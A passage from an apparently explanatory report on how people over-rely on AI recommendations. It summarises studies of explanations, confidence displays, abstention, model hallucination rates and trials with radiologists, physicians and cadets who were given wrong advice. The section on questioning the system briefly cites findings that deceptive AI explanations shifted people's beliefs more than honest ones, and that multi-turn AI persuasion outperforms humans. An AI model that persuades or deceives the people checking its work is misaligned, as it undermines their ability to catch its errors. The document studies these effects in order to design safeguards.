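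Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. A route through a maze is hard to find but easy to trace. Consistent with the earlier research, explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes. They did reduce it in difficult mazes, especially when the explanation was easier to follow. Over-reliance also fell when people could earn more for a correct answer. In the last study, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easy to understand, and on explanations for harder tasks.

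The finding remains useful for thinking about design, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because people can check the answer by tracing the route. The reviewer can't confirm from her screen whether the man will be safe at home, but she can quickly check a single fact that the recommendation depends on. More recent studies have examined what people do when such facts are readily available.

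In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research, which counts here as a refusal. They could also click to open two source documents. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain.

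One claim was that a windmill could turn until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. Someone who read the source document could see that the claim came from a shortened quotation. The full version was about badly placed windmills, and added that one on a good site could produce that much energy in three years or less.

| Explanation | Hit rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
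| None | 64% | 27% |
| Of the verdict | 61% | 24% |
| Of the system's uncertainty | 68% | 29% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, though they followed the familiar pattern in which the group with the higher hit rate also has the higher false-refusal rate. All three groups could clearly tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and explanations did not produce the over-reliance that earlier studies had found.

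Warren and colleagues credit the evidence. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to sources on other websites, 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Some used the explanation together with the evidence and spotted the system's errors where the two did not match.

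This is promising for the claims office, but every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment does not measure how much worse people would have done without them. Participants also had up to five minutes per claim, and the researchers had told them that the evidence was reasonably reliable. The source names had been removed, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of credibility.

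People who received explanations were also less likely to open all the documents. In the groups with explanations, 55% and 57% did so, compared with 83% of people without one. This did no visible harm in the experiment, where the researchers had checked and lightly edited the explanations. In the claims office, the same habit would be dangerous if the summary left out the fall, because a plausible summary could lead the reviewer to skip the physiotherapist's note, even though it was one click away.

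### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, changes the order of events so that people have to think before they can agree. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request.

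Compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, the three designs together reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Because the main result combines the designs, it does not establish how much of the benefit came from committing to an answer first. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy mental effort also benefited more than those who do not, which is a problem for an employer who needs the safeguard to work for everyone on the shift.

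Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the forcing designs also reduced reliance on correct suggestions. Both rates in the decision model therefore went up, the reverse of what happened with the used cars. That increase can be worthwhile when a missed error would do serious harm. For the reviewer with one minute per case, a compulsory 30-second wait would mainly use up half her time.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points to a further weakness of forcing designs. They make people engage with the machine's reasons, but only those for its own choice. Someone who suspects that Friday is wrong gets no help working out whether another week would be right. Tim Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, drops the recommendation and gives people the evidence for and against each option they are considering. The reviewer's screen might list the man's normal recovery time in favour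 of Friday, and the fall, the stairs and the empty flat in favour of a longer stay.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a working version based on "weight of evidence", a standard statistical measure of how much more likely a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. It is the logarithm of a ratio of the same type as h/f. In two experiments, the paper compares this approach with giving a recommendation plus an explanation, and with giving an explanation alone.

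Results for evaluative AI are mixed so far. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) cites an evaluation by Le and colleagues in which the approach improved decisions without taking more time, and participants engaged with the evidence. In the paper's own experiment, however, decisions did not improve significantly and participants made little use of the evidence. They seemed to think much as they would with an ordinary AI recommendation. Presenting evidence for both sides lets people weigh it, but they can also just glance at it.

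In a stricter form of commit-first, the person's and the machine's judgments stay separate throughout, and disagreements go to somebody else, as in the tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated. This prevents a persuasive explanation from leading the first person to abandon a correct answer, but it takes more work because she has to judge every case in full.

### Questioning the system that made the recommendation

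Suppose the reviewer doubts that Friday is safe for this patient and asks about it in a chat box. The system that chose Friday answers her. Its answer will probably be polite, detailed and well organised, and she may feel reassured without having learned anything about the patient.

Marusich and colleagues tested single, fixed explanations, so their results may understate the effect of a conversation. They cite research in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans when it could exchange several messages with someone. They also cite an experiment in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Neither study involved people checking a recommendation at work, but both suggest that pressing the system for more reasons is a risky way to test its recommendation.

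Under the decision model, such reassurance should not change the reviewer's estimate if the system can defend Friday equally well whether or not the man has fallen. The date and page number of the latest physiotherapy note would be a better answer, because she can check the page herself. Mishra and colleagues likewise cite earlier work in which people's ability to independently verify a claim predicted their reliance better than the presence of an explanation did.

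Flaws in an explanation can be informative too. In one earlier experiment that Mishra and colleagues describe, inconsistencies within an AI's explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular. The reviewer needs this kind of change, but it depends on wrong recommendations coming with visibly worse explanations, which may become rarer as models write better.

The same test applies to an AI system that argues against the recommendation. If it objects to every discharge date with equal skill, its objections help staff no more than the banner reminding them that the system makes mistakes. Debate between AI systems can help only to the extent that a wrong answer is harder to defend and the person judging can tell. This seems likely in the broken hip case if the opposing system can find the physiotherapist's note, because "He fell on Tuesday" is difficult to answer. If neither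 system has the note, they can argue at length about average recovery times without helping the reviewer.

### When a second opinion is independent

A second opinion adds information when its errors do not just repeat those of the first. If two systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. If the second system always copies the first, the answer they agree on is still right only 75% of the time. If it copies the first in half of the cases and judges independently in the other half, the figure is about 81%.

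The reviewer cannot tell which of these three situations she is in, because the screen shows two matching answers in each. The same model produced the assessments in the used-car experiment, so they shared background knowledge and possibly mistaken assumptions, even though separate runs on different material made them look independent. A warning label is unlikely to be enough. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation even after learning that only independent support should count.

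People do not handle disagreement much better. Mishra and colleagues describe another study in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on the first AI, whether or not the first AI was right. People advised by a panel of AIs relied on it too much when it was unanimous and hesitated when its members disagreed widely, although a single dissenter sometimes led to better decisions. Mishra and colleagues also cite a finding that showing people each model's reasons as well as the disagreement itself could increase over-reliance. A system that discussed specific points of conflict with the user did better than conventional explanations, perhaps because it directed attention to something that could be resolved.

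Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap, but it does not guarantee independence. Two models can learn the same errors from similar training data, and even very different models will both miss a fall that is not recorded in their shared file. The information the second assessor has read matters at least as much as whether the assessor is a person or a machine. Seeing the first answer also matters, because someone who knows that the system chose Friday may start looking for reasons to agree.

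The insurer could measure how independent the second system is. It would run that system on past recommendations with known outcomes, without showing it the original answers, and count how often it objected to the harmful ones and to the sound ones. Suppose the second system objects to 15% of all recommendations, and to the harmful ones no more often than the rest. Then it is repeating the first system's errors, and its objections don't help the reviewer identify harmful recommendations. Suppose instead that it objects to 60% of the harmful recommendations and 5% of the sound ones. If one recommendation in a hundred is harmful, one that it objects to has about an 11% chance of being harmful, so the reviewer should take the objection seriously.

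That is above the 9.1% at which refusing becomes worthwhile in the claims example, and well within the range where escalating is even better. An approval from the second system would be weaker evidence, because the system would miss four in ten harmful recommendations. The reviewer would need to know both figures and to keep reading the physiotherapist's notes when the two systems agreed.

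## Experiments on displays of uncertainty

A second system's objection is one sign that Friday may be the wrong date. The insurer could also show how uncertain the first system is about its recommendation. For the man with the broken hip, the display could take any of these forms.

| Form | On the reviewer's screen | How the system produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Friday: 85% confident" | From the probabilities the model assigned while writing its answer, from how often repeated runs agree, or by asking the model for a figure |
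| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but Friday looks suitable" | The model writes it, or software adds it when a measure of confidence is low |
| Prediction set | "Friday, Wednesday or the Monday after" | A cut-off chosen on past cases determines which dates stay on the list |
| Reliability record | "Right for 150 of 200 similar patients" | Staff group past cases and count the correct recommendations |
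| Disagreement | "Two of three models chose Friday" | Several models assess the case and software counts their answers |
| Abstention | "No recommendation" | Software withholds the answer when confidence is below a set level |

Some designs are simpler still. A trial with physicians used traffic-light colours, and one with officer cadets used reliability labels.

### Calibration and prediction sets

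A percentage is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 answers marked 80%, about 80 should be right, and if only 60 are, the system is overconfident. Even a calibrated percentage can make a case seem safer to approve than it is. Given the costs in the claims example, if every wrong date is harmful, the reviewer should hold a case marked 90%, because the 10% chance of harm exceeds her 9.1% threshold. If she can escalate, she should approve only cases marked above 97%.

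The reviewer also needs scores that are lower when the recommendation is wrong, which calibration doesn't guarantee. If one recommendation in a hundred is harmful, a system that marked every date "99%" would be perfectly calibrated, but she would see the same figure for this man as for the 99 patients who could safely leave.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured both properties in a puzzle game. A person who could see a target pattern told an AI system which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. One model, GPT-4.1, chose the right piece 53% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to its choices averaged 97%. The researchers corrected this with temperature scaling, which flattens all the probabilities by a common factor, and the average fell to 53%. When they instead asked the model to divide its confidence among the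 pieces, the average was 55%.

Both methods removed most of the overconfidence, but neither made right and wrong choices much easier to tell apart. The best of the three scores was higher for a right placement than for a wrong one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A prediction set replaces the single answer with a list. Suppose the insurer knows the safe discharge dates of 99 past patients. It ranks the probabilities that the system gave to those dates. If the tenth lowest is 12%, the system lists every date to which it gives at least 12% for each new patient. For this man the list might be Friday (45%), Wednesday (30%) and the Monday after (15%).

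This method, called conformal prediction, produces lists that include the right date for at least 90% of patients on average, as long as new patients resemble earlier ones. The guarantee does not apply to each group separately. The list could include the right date for 95% of patients who live with family and only 70% of those who live alone, so a short list for this man would be weaker evidence than the 90% figure implies.

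### What people do with confidence scores

People interpret confidence scores differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified". A claims reviewer who took "85%" to mean that the AI had already checked its answer would have a reason not to read the physiotherapist's note.

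The same researchers then showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, with various indicators of confidence and sources. The indicators had a small effect on how people judged the answers, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People who review claims seldom learn whether a recommendation was right, so their first impression of it may last longer.

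An AI's stated certainty can also affect how sure people feel about their own decisions. Sun reports that in the fact-checking experiment with the windmill claim, people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The AI's stated certainty affected their confidence more than whether its advice was right or wrong. Explaining why the system was uncertain made no difference to people's confidence or to how much they said they relied on the system.

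Some parts of a language model's long answer may be less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show people which parts are uncertain. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, one saw a score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw darker shading on less certain words. Everyone could open links or search the web.

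| Display | Hit rate | False-refusal rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 45% | 23% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 48% | 18% | 65% |
| Shading on each word | 43% | 11% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading increased how often people agreed with the AI overall, from 67% to 73%. This may be because the shading measures one minus the probability that the model gave to each word. A model choosing between "doctor" and "physician" may give each a low probability even though no fact is in doubt, and it can give a high probability to a false number.

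The step-by-step scores instead reduced checking. People who saw them opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no display of uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. Explanations also reduced checking in the experiment with the windmill claim.

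*AI, Take the Wheel* tested confidence scores with 23 experienced quiz players who wanted to win. They played in nine teams, and each team agreed on an answer before seeing the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates. When asked about the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen, which was correct, with 87%. Different people had built the AIs, so the two percentages were not on a common scale.

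A researcher who watched the recordings found that confidence scores guided only 2.2% of the teams' revisions. Those revisions were right 52.3% of the time, though that figure rests on few decisions. Revisions based on the players' own knowledge were right 92.4% of the time. In one round, a team's answer matched that of an AI with 95% confidence, but the players correctly switched to the answer of another AI with 80% confidence because the second AI cited the text of the question.

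The teams learned more from watching the AIs perform. In another part of the game, an AI could answer for a team before anyone had seen its answer, unless the team muted it. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that an AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting, and that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their AIs on, even though 73% of mutings came later than the ideal moment. But the players learned almost immediately whether each answer was right. A reviewer who never hears what happened to her patients cannot build up a record of the AI's accuracy, so the insurer would have to do it for her.

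Showing people an AI's accuracy record may not be enough. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right 49.8% of the time. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done much better by accepting every answer. An overall record is also the same for every patient, like the banner on every file. A record for similar patients could be more useful, but each group needs enough past cases for the count to be informative.

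### Hedges on right and wrong answers

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." tends to make people accept fewer answers, including correct ones. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Accounts of a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues differ in emphasis. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that first-person hedges reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, whereas Poelitz and colleagues report that the hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy.

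Whether a hedge helps depends on where it appears. Poelitz and colleagues tested this by asking 210 people in Britain to read recorded exchanges from the puzzle game and imagine they were giving the instructions. After each message from the AI, people could accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Every response except acceptance counts here as a refusal. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

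| What people saw | Hit rate | False-refusal rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 22% | 21% | 1.0 |
| Message plus a description of the chosen piece | 43% | 21% | 2.0 |
| Description plus hedges on wrong placements only | 64% | 26% | 2.4 |
| Description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 70% | 35% | 2.0 |

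With only the original message, people refused right and wrong placements equally often. Adding a description of the chosen piece doubled how often they refused wrong placements and barely changed how often they refused right ones, because they could compare the description with the instruction. The description did not make the AI seem any less confident.

The perfectly targeted hedges improved the hit rate further, but the researchers had used the correct answers to place them, which no working system could do. In the realistic version, they added a hedge whenever the model's confidence was spread about as widely as in an even choice among four pieces. Of these hedges, 69% were attached to wrong placements, hardly more than the 64% of all placements that were wrong. When a hedge was attached to a correct placement, acceptance fell to 49%, compared with 87% among people who saw the same placement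 without the hedge.

Compared with the description alone, the realistic hedges raised the hit rate by 7 percentage points and the false-refusal rate by 18. Neither change was statistically significant, but people were significantly worse at telling right placements from wrong ones than with the perfectly targeted hedges. They also accepted 62% of the wrong placements that the realistic hedges missed, compared with 56% when nobody saw hedges. That gap may be due to chance, or people may have taken the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

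Poelitz and colleagues also calculated what would happen if three models hedged whenever their uncertainty was above its median. The models would hedge on 57% to 68% of wrong placements and 41% to 48% of right ones. A hedge would therefore be less than twice as likely on a wrong placement as on a right one, but it would have to be more than 9.9 times as likely to justify a hold by the reviewer on its own.

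These participants were judging recorded games, so their refusals had no consequences. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) evaluated scheduling software and found that users felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty. Adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly help. Confidence was unrelated to how well people did the task, so a display that makes staff feel less sure does not necessarily make them more careful.

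### Withholding advice

A system can also abstain from cases where its advice is likely to be poor. The reviewer would then have no Friday date to agree with and would have to read the file herself, if she had more than a minute to do so. This might preserve her willingness to say she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people almost stopped declining to answer questions when they could consult an AI. In one version with 310 people, all the AI's answers were wrong. People were still reluctant to decline when they earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining.

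Abstaining also affects how people treat the advice the system does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions on subjects such as debt and retirement. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. The AI gave one group advice on every decision, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured acceptance.

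Among the people who rated their own financial expertise highest (roughly the top quarter of the sample), 38.2% accepted the later advice if the AI had always advised them, compared with 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among the rest, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People's actual accuracy on the decisions did not predict how they responded to abstention.

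Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted advice when their own first answer was wrong. Experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those in the abstention group accepted it 61% and then 67% of the time. The latter also reported less mental effort in dealing with the advice, which Wolczynski and colleagues suggest as the reason. In their own analysis, though, the reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase.

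The experiment cannot show whether abstention helps people refuse harmful advice, because all the advice was correct. The researchers told participants that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful, but withheld advice at random. The self-rated experts became more receptive even though the remaining advice was no better than before. This is a reason for caution, because if an insurer's system abstained in the wrong cases, its reviewers might trust the harmful recommendations more.

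### How often current models guess

Abstention works only if the system withholds the answers that would have been wrong. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with factual questions in fields such as health, law and software. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The rest are questions that the model answered partially or not at all.

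In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's models guessed much more often. Their rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which launched an earlier version of the test, found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

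These differences matter to someone who has to act on an answer. If two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a hallucination rate of 4% gives fewer than two wrong answers to the other 40, so about 97% of the answers it gives are right. The one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers, so only about 72% of its answers are right. How much a model knows is a poor guide to how often it hallucinates. In the same results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

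The test covers general knowledge, so it cannot show whether a model would abstain when a patient's file is missing a note. It also does not fully measure calibration, because a model that rarely guesses may still attach inaccurate confidence percentages to its answers.

### What a confidence score leaves out

Refusal matters most when an AI is highly confident in a harmful recommendation. In the puzzle game, vaguer instructions made the models both less accurate and less certain. But when Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the models' uncertainty barely changed. The models often shifted their confidence to a single lookalike instead of spreading it across the similar pieces. A claims system might likewise be confident in the wrong record when two 81-year-old men have broken hips. The models tested predate the GPT-6 series,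 and newer ones may handle lookalikes better.

A score also depends on the information the system received. If a man fell on Tuesday but his file stops at last week's assessment, the score stays at 95%, which may have been reasonable before the fall. The outdated target record at Minab, in southern Iran, was a problem of this kind.

A recommendation can be harmful even when the system's prediction is correct. Suppose the system has every note and predicts with 95% confidence that the man will be at home within a week. He will be, because he cannot pay for the nursing facility once his cover ends. The score describes only how likely the prediction is to be correct, but the insurer has used the prediction to justify ending his cover, which harms him.

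The reviewer may also doubt whether an insurer should end anyone's cover while they live alone and cannot climb the stairs to their flat. More facts about the patient may not settle this doubt, because it is about whether the act is permissible. In the decision model, a confidence score can only inform q, the chance that the recommendation is harmful. People have to decide what counts as harm and how many needless days of care are worth accepting to prevent it. They may also rule out some acts regardless of the expected outcome. An officer can be 99% sure that a car is carrying an enemy commander and still have to refuse the strike because there are children in the back seat.

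If a system displayed a second percentage for moral doubt, nobody could calibrate it as they would a forecast, because no later event reveals which moral view was right. The probabilities that some philosophers assign to rival moral views have the same problem. A screen could report that 40% of experienced reviewers would refuse a discharge like this one. That might be a good reason to escalate, but it does not measure how wrong the discharge is. The two kinds of doubt also call for different responses. The reviewer can resolve a doubt about the fall by opening a note, whereas a doubt about the insurer's rule has to reach someone who can change the rule.

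### What the screen should show

The most useful additions in these experiments gave people information they could compare with what they already knew, such as a description of the chosen piece or a citation from the question. In the claims office, the display should start with the age and source of the data, for example "Based on the hospital's assessment from nine days ago". Software can copy both from the record, so the model cannot invent them.

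The display should also list what the system did not check. The insurer can produce this list by comparing the documents in the file with those the system received. "Not read: 43 scanned pages, including physiotherapy notes from this week" would give the reviewer a specific reason to hesitate, and a link could take her to the notes. The list should be short, and the insurer should measure whether reviewers open the link, because the step-by-step scores in the medical experiment led people to check less.

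Finally, the reviewer should see what would change the answer. The insurer can find this out by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the system. If adding a recent fall to the record changes the date, the screen can show "A fall in the past week would extend the stay by ten days". The reviewer then knows to look for a fall, and she can find it in Tuesday's note.

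## Trials in which clinicians and officer cadets received wrong advice

Most participants in the experiments on explanations and uncertainty were new to the task. A radiologist with fifteen years of practice or a claims reviewer who has handled hundreds of hip fracture claims knows much more that could help them spot a wrong suggestion. To find out how much this knowledge helps, researchers give professionals or trainees realistic cases, put deliberate errors into some of the advice, and measure how often they follow it.

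How harmful wrong advice appears depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly alone, 85% with correct AI advice and 50% with wrong AI advice. Wrong advice lowers her accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with working alone, and by 35 compared with receiving correct advice. Some of the best-known trials allow only the second comparison, because every participant had access to advice.

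### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

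| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the ratings wrong. The very experienced group had over 15 years' experience on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the risk, which in a clinic could lead to needless biopsies.

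Nobody rated the images without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that the ratings affected no patients. He takes the study as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at any level of experience, but not as an estimate of how often this happens in routine screening.

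In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later they read the same images with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median reader caught 71% of these alone and only 39% with the tool. The tool's errors were omissions, so the readers had no recommendation to refuse. Eye-tracking cameras recorded a small drop in how actively readers searched those images, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second.

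Surprisingly, the tool's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. The median reader correctly cleared 21% of the wrongly marked mammograms when working alone and 39% with the tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the tool. Only two did so with it, even though it had put three marks on the image. The marks had scores of 10% and 35%, and such low scores may have reassured readers.

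Readers were less likely to report a cancer when they used the tool, both where the tool had missed one and where it had wrongly flagged one. This looks more like a change in response bias than readers simply following the tool's advice. The order of the readings may also have mattered, because everyone read with the tool second.

### Heatmaps

Hospitals could try to protect clinicians from wrong advice by showing them why the AI reached its conclusion. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in 2022 and 2023 with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The AI's predictions came with explanations for 226 clinicians but not for the other 231.

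Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that an ordinary AI with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over baseline, while a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, the AI does more good than harm only if fewer than about 28% of its predictions are biased. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) notes that the image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from the wrong advice.

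A smaller study found the opposite. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with AI ratings, then with AI ratings plus heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the system. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, to keep the errors plausible.

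AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the AI's altered rating appeared before the radiologist had decided, radiologists followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. Practice may explain some of this improvement, because the heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same images twice. In the researchers' statistical model, heatmaps reduced the odds of following a wrong rating by 44%, less than the 62% implied by the raw counts.

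If the benefit is real, the effort of checking may explain why the two studies disagree. A heatmap on a mammogram points to a spot that a breast radiologist can judge within seconds, but a hospital doctor with less training in reading images may not know whether the coloured area matters. A study of six people cannot settle this, and Pesapane himself warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the system looked but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

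The same study also tested having people commit to an answer first, as in the cognitive forcing experiment with photographs of meals. For half of the altered cases, the radiologists gave their own rating before seeing the AI's. In 33.9% of those cases they then switched from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one, barely below the 36.1% of cases in which they went wrong after seeing the AI's rating first. Pesapane still recommends reading the images before opening the AI's output, and calls this the simplest protection available. His results suggest it is not enough if the doctor can easily revise the answer afterwards.

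### Physicians with AI training

Qazi and colleagues ran two trials with physicians in Pakistan who had already taken courses on using language models. The 44 participants in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

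Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, physicians may have lost about 28 points on each case with an error. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss may have been greater among those who relied on it.

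The trial does not measure how much the training helped because, as Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison. Without the training, the planted errors might have lowered performance by 25 points, or by the same 14. The result does show that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a 20-hour course.

### A benchmark score and a traffic light

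The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested whether on-screen cues could help. This time all 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained errors in three of the six cases. Half of them also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, which was the same for every case. The other was a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation for each case.

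The researchers set the traffic light by averaging three AI models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. The registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself, so only two of the three came from other companies. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above, and green only if it was 100%.

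Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the loss in the 2025 trial, though the trials used different models and physicians. It is also one of the better results for any display tested on professionals. But the true effect could be slight or substantial, and the trial did not establish how the cues worked.

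Because the physicians in the treatment group saw both cues, either one could have produced the whole benefit. The benchmark score, like the banner on every claims file, could only have made physicians more careful in general, but the traffic light could have directed their attention to the bad cases. An insurer would need to know which cue worked before copying the design, because the score costs almost nothing to display but the light requires three more AI assessments for every case. A trial with four groups (no cue, the score, the light, and both) would show which one worked.

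The overall score also combines flawed and sound cases. Under the scoring plan on the clinical-trials site (Syfrah, 2026), physicians could earn 18 points for the best final diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable one, and fewer for listing alternatives, supporting and opposing findings, and next steps. So a physician who became more careful could gain points in a sound case just by writing a fuller answer. The 7.6 points are not an increase in the hit rate, and the cues could also have raised the false-refusal rate.

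The traffic light may also catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the models rating the recommendations had not made those mistakes themselves. In a working hospital, the light would have to catch GPT-5.1's own errors, and GPT-5.1 would be one of the three models doing the rating.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

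In a study by Kahn and colleagues in May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds. After each first answer, a "team member", described as either an AI or a human analyst, usually offered an identification that was right or wrong at random. The cadet could then keep the first answer or change it. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. The civilians had attended university and were no older than 25.

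| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Modelled rate of switching when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

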